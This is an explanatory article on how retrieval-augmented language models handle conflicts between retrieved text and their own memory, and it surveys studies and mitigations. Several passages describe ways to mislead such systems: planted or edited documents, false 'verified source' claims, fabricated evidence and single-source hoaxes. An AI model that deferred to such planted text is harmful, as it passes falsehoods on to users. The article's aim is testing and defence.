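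The evidence for the account is uneven. Instructions have a large, clear effect, at least on the proprietary models. The claim about coherence rests on comparing older studies, although Fouilhé and colleagues' results with longer passages support it. The middle column is harder to interpret because the message that followed the model's own answer also warned of a disagreement, which might have made the models more cautious even if they had not answered first.

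With those reservations, the account explains most of the conflicting results. Models tend to copy when they see one coherent text, when they have no firm memory of the subject, or when the instructions favour the document. They are more likely to answer from memory when the text is incoherent or absurd, when the fact is well known, or when another passage or an earlier reply gives the same answer as their memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) altered the answer in every passage and found that models relied less on memory as the number of passages grew.

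A standard RAG system resembles the condition with the sentence alone, so its model will usually follow the retrieved text. A chatbot that answers from memory and searches only when the user objects is closer to the middle column. Searching in a new conversation may help because the earlier answer is no longer in the context.

Models may be more likely to answer from memory when a fact changes often. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes experiments in which contradicting text changed models' answers less for such facts than for facts that never change. This is unfortunate because changing facts are a main reason for using retrieval. Jeripity Venkata found no comparable effect in PopQA, but most of its questions concern stable facts, such as who directed a film. Augenstein also reports that artificial tests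 exaggerate how often models reject a context, and that knowledge conflicts are rare in text from real searches.

### Small models and unused passages

Small models sometimes fail to use a passage even when they have no competing memory. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters on 756 questions, with the expected answer always in the top passage. When given the passage, Qwen2.5-7B, the largest, correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong without it. It also gave wrong answers to 41.6% of the questions it had previously got right.

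Since the model knew 18.5% of the answers to begin with, the net effect on accuracy was

$$\Delta=0.815\times14.6-0.185\times41.6\approx+4.2\text{ points}$$

Passages from an ordinary retriever, which often missed the answer, caused a net loss of about 3 points. In a smaller trial with the 3-billion-parameter version, telling the model to use the context only if it helped made almost no difference.

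A preference for memory can't explain these results, because the model also stopped giving some correct answers that it had given from memory. In 61% of its failures, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% the model declined to answer. When asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3-billion-parameter version replied that the peninsula is a large body of water.

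The figures probably overstate the problem. A passage qualified if it contained the words of the answer, so a page that mentioned Denmark in passing could count as evidence about Jutland. Pandey also required an exact match, and accepting partial or wordy answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size, answered 80.5% of *ClashEval*'s questions correctly when given the page each question was written from. A team that wants to run a small model on its own hardware should therefore test it on passages that people have verified as answering the question.

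### Three instructions, three correct answers

Whether a memory answer is an error depends on what the user asked for. A compliance officer may want answers only from approved documents, while a tutor may want the model to rely on what it knows and consult a text when unsure. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, distinguish three instructions. For a question that the model can answer from memory, they require different responses:

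| | Text agrees with memory | Text contradicts memory | Text is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | The shared answer | The text's answer | "I don't know" |
| Context first | The shared answer | The text's answer | The memory answer |
| Memory first | The shared answer | The memory answer | The memory answer |

Ignoring a retrieved text that contradicts the model's memory is therefore an error under the first two instructions and correct under the third. The table concerns whether the model follows the instruction, not whether its answer is accurate.

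Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and counted a question as correct only if the model gave the required response in all nine situations. This standard is strict, since a model with an independent 90% chance of being right in each situation would pass only 39% of the questions. No model passed as many as half of the questions, and the smaller Llama model came close to zero on some tests. The larger models did better than the smaller ones, by more than 35 points in some cases.

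The context-only instruction improved results by up to 23% when the text differed from memory but lowered them by up to 17% when retrieval was ideal. Its effect also depended on the model family. With contradictory text, it raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by nearly 20% compared with the other two instructions but lowered Llama 3.1's by up to 10.2%. These models are from 2024, and the proprietary models that Jeripity Venkata tested followed such instructions much better. However, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still followed the document on more than half of the questions even when told not to.

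A developer should therefore decide which of the three policies the product needs and write it into the prompt before counting any answer as a failure. The prompt's wording affects the results. When Wu, Wu and Zou replaced a strict instruction to follow the document with one that encouraged reasonable judgment, GPT-4 followed the document less often, especially when its confidence in its own answer was high.

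### A test with altered documents

A team can run the standard experiment on its own system in an afternoon, using about 100 questions that the model answers correctly both without any documents and with the relevant one. Questions about public companies, laws or well-known products might work, but questions about ACME's private revenue figures would not, because the model has no memory of them.

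To keep false figures from reaching users, the team copies the documents into a separate test collection, then changes the answer wherever it appears there. It should also change anything that would reveal the alteration, such as a total that no longer adds up. Some changes should be small and others large, since models are less likely to adopt implausible values. The team puts the altered passages straight into the prompt, along with the product's real instructions, so that a failed search can't affect the results. It then counts how many replies give the original answer, the altered answer, some other answer or no answer.

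Under a context-only or context-first policy, every original answer counts as a failure. If the model fails on four of 100 questions, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%. With no failures, it could still be as high as about 3%. Asking each question in several wordings would show whether the result depends on the phrasing. The test is also worth repeating as a follow-up, after the model has answered without documents.

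Altered documents show whether the model follows the text, but in practice the harmful case is a correct page that fails to override an outdated memory. The team can test for this with facts that have changed since the model's training, such as a new chief executive or a revised tax rate. It keeps the questions that the model gets wrong without documents, supplies the current page, and counts how often the model still gives the old answer. These questions become unusable as newer models learn the new facts, so *FutureBench* (2026) adds questions about new events. It measures both how often models use correct evidence and how often they adopt a planted falsehood.

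## When the model believes a false or unreliable source

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, advised people to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In a blog post about the episode, Google blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". The search had found a page on the right topic, and the answer was faithful to that page, but the advice was false.

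The post also discusses the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had written about this seriously, a situation that Google calls a data void. One of the few relevant pages was satire that had ended up on a geological software company's website, and AI Overviews linked to it.

Google responded with more than a dozen changes, such as limiting satire and user posts, and showing no generated answer for some queries. But on 12 June, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still described glue on pizza as a "persistent recommendation".

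### Why a faithful answer inherits errors

Suppose the retrieved text is false for a share *f* of questions. The system's overall accuracy is then

$$A=(1-f)\,A_{\text{true}}+f\,A_{\text{false}}$$

where the two terms on the right are its accuracy with true text and with false text. A model that readily follows its context, as most did in *ClashEval*, will usually do well with true text and badly with false text. That is a good trade in a carefully edited collection, where *f* is small, and a riskier one on the open web.

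Retrieval can also remove clues that would warn a human reader. Someone browsing a forum sees a joke among other jokes and can read the replies, but the model may receive only the extracted passage.

### What makes a page convincing to a model

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked models contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave the models two paragraphs from real web pages, one supporting each answer, and measured how often the models' answers matched each paragraph. Then they edited the paragraphs and measured again.

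Wan and colleagues found that models accepted a paragraph substantially more often when it included a sentence merely announcing that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either made no difference or made the models less likely to accept the paragraph. Fluency had a small effect, with LLaMA-2 accepting text slightly more often when its wording was more predictable. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the study left out web addresses and publication dates, so it tested the effect of a page's wording, not its publisher. Still, the retriever is more likely to return a page that closely matches the question, and the model is more likely to accept it.

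*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how the type of source affects which information a model prefers. It showed 13 open models two conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organisations, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

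Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government source over social media. When the social media table appeared twice, under two different users' names, the models' answer probabilities shifted by an average of 33.9 points. When it appeared twice under the same user's name, they shifted by 30.0 points. When it appeared once with both users' names above it, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government source. They responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people making a claim. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so models that reason may do better.

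Claims of authority can also lead models to change correct answers. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions stating that, according to "the verified source", the answer was a particular wrong one. In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note changed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. The strength of the claim mattered in the five open models, where a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer had the least effect. Anyone can put the same false claim of verification on a web page.

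Kumar and Chopra weakened a model's deference to wrong sources by editing its internal state as it ran. In Qwen3.5, the share of trivia answers that followed the wrong source fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. They did not test whether the edited model still learned from correct sources, which a retrieval system needs it to do.

False evidence can also make a model accept claims it would otherwise reject. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 identified 96.0% of a set of realistic false claims as misinformation. That figure fell to 63.6% with fabricated supporting evidence and to 58.8% after a second round of fabrication.

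*IRB* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Leading models that already had the right answer tended to keep it when retrieval failed, and reasoning models made fewer errors in this situation. But the paper counted retrieval as correct only if it returned every document needed. Many of the retrieval failures therefore probably involved unhelpful text rather than persuasive falsehoods.

### Fasolino's test of altered passages

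*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) studies passages altered after the search returned them, as could happen if someone edited a stored document. Software swapped names, changed numbers or inserted negations, so that a passage might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. The system gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B three passages per question and told it to answer only from them or reply "Not enough information".

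The software often found nothing to change. When it tried to alter a number in all three passages, it succeeded only 6% of the time. Fasolino therefore grouped the results by how many passages had actually changed:

| Passages altered | Runs | Correct answers lost | Replies containing the false value | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
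| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Of the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passages, the "lost" column gives the share that it no longer answered correctly after the alteration. Abstentions count as lost, so the 72.0% is not the rate at which the model stated falsehoods. The model repeated a planted value in at most 23.5% of runs, and it mostly abstained when three passages were altered.

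The model sometimes repeated a falsehood even when it declined to commit to an answer. It did so in 57.6% of the replies that contained a planted value. It repeated swapped names and changed numbers in 15.2% of runs, but repeated inserted negations in only 1.1%, although the software that counted the negations may have missed some.

The row with no altered passages is a useful control, because the software tried to change those passages and failed. An earlier version of the study had no such control, because a programming error had altered one passage even in the baseline. Anyone running a similar test should confirm that the baseline prompts are identical and count the edits in the others.

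The exact rates can't be assumed to apply to other systems because they come from one small model and 37 distinct questions. The 95% confidence interval for three altered passages is also wide, from 51.5% to 92.0%. The edits were crude and sometimes left contradictions in the text. Xie and colleagues' experiments suggest that a coherent false passage might be more persuasive.

### Why using only the context removes a check

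Fasolino also ran three control conditions, each with 147 runs. The model answered 77.6% of questions correctly with clean retrieved passages and 83.7% with no passages. It abstained every time when given three true but irrelevant passages.

The model could correctly answer many of the questions without retrieval that it declined to answer with it. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without the retrieved passages but replied "Not enough information" with them.

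The gap between 83.7% and 77.6% is weak evidence that retrieval lowered accuracy, because it amounts to only nine runs and the closed-book condition needed a different prompt. The 147 abstentions are much stronger evidence that the model obeyed its instructions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, found that further training could reduce excessive refusals, but that better refusal behaviour did not necessarily improve overall accuracy.

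The same tendency to follow the passage makes the model vulnerable when the passage is false. If the model remembers the answer as Paris and the passage gives Madrid, the disagreement is a sign that one of them is wrong, but a model instructed to use only the context is supposed to ignore that sign. All five models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed a false document almost every time under such an instruction, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

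The instruction can still be the right choice, because the model has no memory of ACME's revenue to compare with the filing, and its memory of a recently changed tax rate is likely to be wrong. But a developer who uses the instruction has to check the documents some other way, because the model's answers will no longer contradict them.

### Asking for the model's own answer first

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tried to restore the model's check of retrieved text against its own knowledge. Their prompt tells the model to state the answer that the retrieved text implies, then its own answer, and to compare the two. If they conflict, the model identifies the statement that caused the conflict, considers whether it contradicts established history or science, and then gives a final answer.

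A worst-case test used 500 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and supplied the misconception as the only retrieved text. Ordinary RAG answered 15.0% correctly, and the comparison prompt raised this to 62.0%. The test had no closed-book run, so it is unclear how many questions the model could have answered correctly without the retrieved text.

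A larger test used 2,250 questions, each with its original text and with an altered version. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| Own answer first | 67.2% | 78.1% |

The method gains 15.1 points when the text is false but loses 17.7 when it is true. Putting these figures into the formula for overall accuracy gives the share of false text at which the two approaches break even:

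$$f=\frac{17.7}{17.7+15.1}\approx54\%$$

The method would be worthwhile only for a collection that is wrong more often than right. Chen and colleagues present it as a way to diagnose conflicts, not as a product feature, and it takes about three times as much computation as ordinary RAG.

Using the method only where it is needed would avoid most of the loss, but that requires detecting the conflicts. When software chose 30% of the altered questions for the full procedure, accuracy was 68.5%, only about one point higher than expected from random selection. A simpler prompt, which told the model to use the context unless it conflicted with established facts, reached 73.5% on altered text. It achieved more than two-thirds of the full method's gain, though there is no matching figure for true text.

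Memory can't explain all of the improvement. Without any documents, the model answered only 44.7% of these questions correctly, so many of its correct answers must have come from clues that the alterations left in the text. A page written from scratch to support a falsehood would offer fewer clues.

The written comparison may also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. When the researchers inserted a statement into it that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the context, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same statement barely changed the accuracy of three Claude models, so a reviewer can't assume that the comparison determined the answer.

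### How invented stories come to look confirmed

In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, the search specialist Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, for industry news. It reported that Google had released a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", which never happened. Both of its citations led to AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs, and the story had spread to other sites. Ray suspects that the false report began in one AI-written article and that automated sites then copied it from one another, which gave AI search tools more pages to cite.

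A single false source can be enough to mislead a model if nobody else has written on the subject. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked technology journalists by their hot dog eating and put himself first, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, according to Futurism, Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating his claims, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

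Ray had run a similar test in January with an article about a fake Google update, which said Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within a day, AI Overviews presented the update as fact. ChatGPT repeated it too, but noted that it didn't match Google's official communications. Google told the BBC that data voids can lead to poor results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. These single demonstrations on obscure subjects show that the failure is easy to produce, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

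On subjects with plenty of web pages, AI-written text can crowd out other sources without lowering accuracy. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then gradually added 20 AI-written articles for each question that recombined the pages' contents. When these articles made up two-thirds of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy stayed close to 68% with a word-matching retriever and rose slightly when a language model ranked the results. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice that the sources had become rewrites of one another.

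Deliberately misleading articles did much worse. They took 19% of the top places when word matching ranked the results and almost none when the language model did, and the answers hardly ever cited them. This is encouraging for popular questions, where true pages compete with false ones, but the hot dog case had no such competition.

Future systems may also retrieve their own earlier output. In simulations, *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that even one article written by a model could disproportionately influence that model's answers. It is not yet known whether safeguards in real products can prevent this.

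An agent that is free to keep searching may still not find the truth. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) created fictional websites containing over 15,000 articles and kept only questions that GPT-5 could not reliably answer from memory. They then placed one plausible false article at the top of the first set of search results. The accuracy of GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although true articles were still available and it could use its tools up to 100 times. The agents rarely searched further when the evidence conflicted, and they remained confident in their wrong answers.

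An agent may use a claim that a model would reject if asked to judge it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) used 5,933 misleading texts to test agents that write long reports. Models had consistently classified these texts as misleading while the test was being prepared, but the agents could still adopt the texts' false conclusions.

People can also plant false documents, and Fasolino cites research in which a small number of planted documents steered a system's answers. A company can reduce this risk in its own collection by restricting who may add or edit documents and keeping a record of changes, but it can't do this for the web.

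### What source ratings and independent origins can repair

One repair is to rate sources and use the ratings in the search. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a rating for its type of source:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s)$$

Suppose a forum post has a similarity to the query of 0.9 and a reliability rating of 0.5, while a health agency's page has 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying the two numbers gives the forum post 0.45 and the agency's page 0.54, so the agency's page ranks first. In a test on 120 health documents, ranking this way raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. But this result depends on the assumption that the documents' metadata identified the weak sources.

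Real pages are harder to rate. A rating for a geological software company would not have revealed that one of its pages was satire, and a low rating for forums would push down first-hand advice that may exist nowhere else. Reranking also does nothing in a data void, where the only page on the subject comes first whatever its score. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes two other ways to use ratings. A system can remove low-rated sources before ranking, or give the model a description of each source along with its text. If it removes the only page on a subject, it must abstain or answer from memory.

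Another fix is to count independent origins instead of pages. Suppose each of two pages has a 10% chance of containing a particular error. If their authors worked independently, the chance that both pages contain it is only 1%. If one author copied the other, that chance is still 10%, and the second page adds no evidence.

Software can easily remove exact copies, but AI rewriting changes the words while keeping the claim, so the system has to trace where each page got its information. Many pages don't disclose this. Requiring several origins for each claim would also reject some true answers. For example, ACME's filing may be the only source for its revenue.

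Telling a model to ignore repetition takes less work than fine-tuning it but is less effective. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, this instruction weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the models' original ranking of sources. Fine-tuning a small Gemma model and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by 78.3% when government and social media sources conflicted. The training and test data were both simple tables, so it is unclear how well this would work on ordinary web pages.

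None of these repairs can confirm a new claim that appears on only one unrated page and that the model has no other information about. The system can at least show the user that the claim has only one source. When Gizmodo later asked about the hot dog ranking, ChatGPT traced the story to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to Germain's post, though by then it could also find news coverage of the hoax.

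A team can test its own system by adding one plausible page about an invented subject to a private copy of its collection. It can then count how often the answers present the page's claims as fact and how often they mention that the claims come from a single source. The test page should stay off the open web, where it could spread. Ray deleted the article about the fake Google update after feeds and automated sites had begun to spread it.

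## Deciding which source to believe when they disagree

A search usually returns several pages, which may contradict one another and the model's memory. For example, a search for how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage may return pages that give 35, 37 and 38. Each figure was probably right when its author wrote it, so the system should use the newest. In other disagreements, the newest page is no more likely to be right than the others, and some questions have more than one right answer.

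### Kinds of disagreement

The marriage question is one of 458 that Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected for *DRAGged into Conflicts*. They gathered Google results for the questions, had trained annotators read them, and sorted the disagreements by the answer that each calls for:

| Disagreement | Example | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | The number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage | The newest figure |
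| Differing opinions or findings | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | A neutral summary of each side |
| Several compatible answers | "CI" in the police: confidential informant or circle inspector | All the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Plain error | *Prison Break* season 5 came out on 4 April or 30 May 2017 | The right date (4 April) alone |

Some disagreements between sources disappear when the full text is read. Search snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles show that the dates belong to different events in the company's history. A system that passes only short extracts to the model can therefore create a conflict that isn't in the sources.

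### How often pages disagree

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Google results disagree, using only factual questions that people had labelled unambiguous. Annotators read up to ten results per question and found more than one answer for 25% of the questions. The rate was about 20% for "who" questions and almost 40% for "how" questions. Yuan and colleagues (2026), cited in *Don't Pick a Winner*, found contradicting paragraphs for 57% of web queries. The two studies used different questions, so a team would have to sample its own queries to learn its own rate.

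Misinformation seems to cause few of these conflicts. The annotators in Cattan and colleagues' study found five cases of it, compared with 62 of outdated information and 115 of differing opinions. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions don't describe ordinary searches. They do suggest that a system will need to compare dates or report a debate more often than it will need to identify a false claim.

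### What models do with contradictory pages

Kurfali and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three incompatible statements in long documents. Models almost always chose one without any sign of uncertainty.

Models are also less accurate when search results conflict. In the study of Google results, GPT-4o-mini gave the expected answer to 54.1% of questions whose results agreed and 42.5% of those whose results conflicted. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 53.1% and 35.8%. Questions that produce conflicting pages may be harder for other reasons, so the conflict may not explain the whole difference.

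One way to resolve a conflict is to take a majority vote among the sources, as the human annotators most often did. But only 29% of the conflicting questions had an answer that at least half of the results supported. Telling the models to use majority vote raised Claude's accuracy on these questions by 1.9 points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by the same amount, or about four questions each. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping only results from trusted sites. This lowered GPT-4o-mini's score for word overlap with the expected answer from 59.3 to 57.5 on conflicting questions and from 70.1 to 63.6 on the rest, presumably because the filter removed some useful pages.

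An answer can also contain the right fact and still mishandle the disagreement. One response in Cattan and colleagues' tests gave both *Prison Break* dates as fact, each with a citation. It would have passed a test that checked only whether the right date appeared and whether the citations supported the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, included the right answer 90.8% of the time, and the search results supported 96.2% of its factual sentences, but only 68.3% of its responses treated the disagreement appropriately. It did worst on differing opinions (36.2%), where it tended to present only one side or strongly favour one. When a page was out of date, it often hedged between the old figure and the new one.

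Asking the model to identify the kind of disagreement before answering raised the overall result from 68.3% to 76.6%, and the result for differing opinions to 73.3%, but it takes a second call to the model. It may also do slight harm where the pages agree, since the result there fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, or about six questions. When the researchers supplied the correct kind of disagreement, the overall result reached 89.3%, so much of the remaining difficulty is in recognising the kind. An automated grader scored the answers and matched people on 89 of 100 examples, which makes the large gains credible but not the small loss.

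### RAMDocs and the cost of choosing one answer

A single search can return sources that disagree for different reasons. Someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born may get one page about the basketball player (born in 1963), one about the professor (born in 1956), and one with a false date. A good answer gives both people's birth years and leaves out the false date.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test of 500 questions. Each question has one to three valid answers, each with one to three supporting documents. For each question, the researchers also added up to two documents with a planted falsehood and up to two that were irrelevant or of poor quality. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

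They compared three approaches. One puts all the documents into a single prompt. Another, Astute RAG, has the model write down what it remembers, groups this text with the retrieved documents according to which ones agree, and answers from the group that looks most reliable. The third, their own MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies propose answers, another call to the model summarises them, and the copies may then revise their answers, for up to three rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct responses:

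| | Single prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

These scores understate how well the models did, because a response with two of three valid answers gets no credit. The debate helped all three models, but for Llama the gain over a single prompt is only nine questions in 500. The debate also takes many more model calls, about 20 for three full rounds with an average of 5.5 documents, though it stops early if no copy changes its answer.

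Astute RAG's results show that choosing the most reliable group discards valid answers along with false ones. On another test, in which every question had several valid answers and no planted falsehoods, it scored 15.0% with GPT-4o-mini, while the single prompt scored 51.5%.

Repetition also reduced accuracy here. When one valid answer had a single supporting document and the other had three, the single prompt's accuracy was up to 8% lower than with equal support. Adding up to three false documents to two true ones lowered the accuracy of both the single prompt and Astute RAG by 46%. MADAM-RAG also lost accuracy but remained the most accurate of the three.

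### When to answer and when to abstain

When a single retrieved text contradicts the model's memory, the system can't count how many pages support each answer, and it often has no second source to consult. Pham and Tran's *Don't Pick a Winner* treats the choice as a bet in which a system scores +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is the penalty scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence target of 0.5. The system should therefore give its most probable answer only if that answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and otherwise abstain. A product in which errors do more harm would need a higher threshold.

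Most methods don't estimate *q* for each source. They follow a rule that their designers fixed in advance, such as preferring the context or preferring memory. Let *p* be the share of contexts that are right, among those that give an answer. Like overall accuracy with true and false text, a rule's overall score is a weighted average of its score with right contexts, S(1), and its score with wrong ones, S(0):

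$$S(p)=p\,S(1)+(1-p)\,S(0)$$

The formula gives a straight line when plotted against *p*. The rule determines the line's two endpoints, and the document collection determines where the system falls between them. The formula assumes that collections differ only in *p*, so that a wrong context is equally misleading in all of them.

### Where following the context stops paying

Pham and Tran built GRACE, a test that keeps the question fixed and changes the context. Each context is a set of facts from Wikidata's knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as the one from Richard Dawkins to his doctoral adviser. One version of the context is correct. In the other three, software removes the link that leads to the answer, replaces it with a false one, or adds a false link beside the true one. The main results use 675 questions, each with all four versions of the context.

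The table applies the formula to the language model Qwen3.5-35B. Scores range from −100 (every answer wrong) to 100 (every answer right). The ordinary prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge, but it mostly followed the context. Astute RAG relies more on the model's own knowledge.

| Share of right contexts | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −63.9 | −30.3 | 3.3 | 36.9 | 70.5 |
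| Astute RAG | −8.4 | 3.7 | 15.9 | 28.0 | 40.1 |

The two lines cross where

$$70.5p-63.9(1-p)=40.1p-8.4(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{55.5}{85.9}\approx64.6\%$$

The ordinary prompt does worse than Astute RAG when fewer than about two in three contexts are right. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 23%. Llama abstained more often when the context was wrong, so following the context did less harm. A developer therefore can't assume that one model's threshold applies to another.

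Someone who knew *p* could use Astute RAG when *p* is below 64.6%, where the two lines cross, and the ordinary prompt when it is above. The score then follows the higher line, so its graph bends upwards at the crossing. Each further rule adds another line and possibly another bend. The best attainable score follows the highest line at every *p*, which makes it a convex curve, one that never bends downwards. A fixed rule reaches this curve only at the values of *p* where it is the best choice, and adjusting the rule only replaces one straight line with another.

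To estimate *p*, people have to check a sample of retrieved texts, but a rough estimate is enough because the two approaches score almost the same near the crossing. Even if the true share were 10 points past the crossing, using the wrong approach with Qwen would lower the score by less than 9 points.

### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't settle it

Documents are right less often when they conflict with the model's memory than they are overall. Suppose, hypothetically, that the documents are right on 95% of questions and the model's memory on 90%, independently. Out of 1,000 questions, only the document would be right on 95, and only memory would be right on 45. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the document about two-thirds of the time, compared with its 95% accuracy overall.

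Evidence *E* about the particular question can then shift these odds. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{document right}\mid E)}{P(\text{memory right}\mid E)}=\frac{95}{45}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{document right})}{P(E\mid\text{memory right})}$$

The size of a disagreement doesn't by itself show which source is right, though software can measure it easily. If a document gives a tax rate of 20% and the model's answer without it is 25%, the gap is five percentage points whichever is right. If gaps of that size are equally common when the document is right and when the model is right, the last fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change.

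A large gap between the document's answer and the model's could still count against the document in collections where the documents' errors are usually absurd and the model's are usually small. Pham and Tran examined this on GRACE using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the context changes the model's probabilities for the next token. When the context was wrong, Llama's average divergence showed no measurable difference between questions it could answer from memory (0.375) and questions it got wrong from memory (0.367).

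That comparison only partly tests their argument, because every context in it was wrong. A full test would compare conflicts in which the context was right with conflicts in which memory was right. In 68% of 300 pairs, the divergence was higher with a wrong context than with the right context for the same question, so a high divergence is a weak sign that the context may be wrong.

### Context-aware decoding and AdaCAD

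Some methods respond to a conflict by strengthening the influence of the context. Context-aware decoding, or CAD, runs the model twice for each token, with and without the retrieved text. If ℓ is the model's raw score for a possible next token, CAD chooses tokens by

$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{with context}}-\alpha\,\ell_{\text{without context}}$$

Suppose a page places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. With the page, the model gives "Madrid" a score of 3 and "Paris" 2. Without it, the scores are 0 and 4. If α is 1, "Madrid" gets 2 × 3 − 0 = 6 and "Paris" gets 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. Between these two tokens, the probability of "Madrid" rises from 73% to 99.8%, partly because the formula subtracts the 4 that the model gave the correct answer without the page.

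CAD keeps α fixed, at 1 in these tests. AdaCAD sets it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each step, which ranges from 0 to about 0.69. Its designers assumed that a large divergence means the context contains information the model lacks. When the context is wrong and the model is right, the same calculation pushes the model towards the error.

Pham and Tran tested this on 267 questions that Llama could answer without any context, supplying a wrong context for each:

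| | Ordinary prompt | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 19.9% | 47.9% | 69.7% |
| Abstentions | 68.2% | 40.8% | 17.6% |
| Right answers | 12.0% | 11.2% | 12.7% |

When the contexts for the same questions were right, AdaCAD did best, answering 92.8% correctly compared with 81.1% for the ordinary prompt. Over all 675 questions, AdaCAD scored 66.8 with right contexts and −61.5 with wrong ones, while the ordinary prompt scored 55.7 and −19.1. By the formula above, AdaCAD is worth using with this model only if at least 79% of contexts are right.

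Pham and Tran conclude that the amplification turned abstentions into wrong answers, but the prompts also differed. The ordinary prompt told the model how to abstain, while the decoding methods used a different prompt, which may account for some of the difference. Stronger amplification also can't be the whole cause, because AdaCAD gave more wrong answers than CAD even though its α is always smaller. Even so, using these methods clearly risks replacing abstentions with wrong answers. Both methods also need a second pass for every token and access to the model's raw scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

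### Pham and Tran's own method and where it fails

Pham and Tran instead collect evidence about the model's memory separately. The model first writes short notes from memory about the question and the retrieved facts. It does this six times, because its notes tend to repeat when it has learned something and vary when it is guessing. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then reads the context and the notes together and reports what each implies.

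Finally, a second trained component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. Its training data had right contexts 25% of the time. For a collection with a different share *p*, it multiplies the odds of every answer taken from the context by

$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{0.25/0.75}$$

Suppose the selector gives such an answer a 40% chance of being right, or odds of 2 to 3. If 90% of the collection's contexts are right, the odds are multiplied by 27 and the chance rises to 95%. If only 10% are right, the odds are divided by 3 and the chance falls to 18%. The system would give the answer with the first collection but not with the second.

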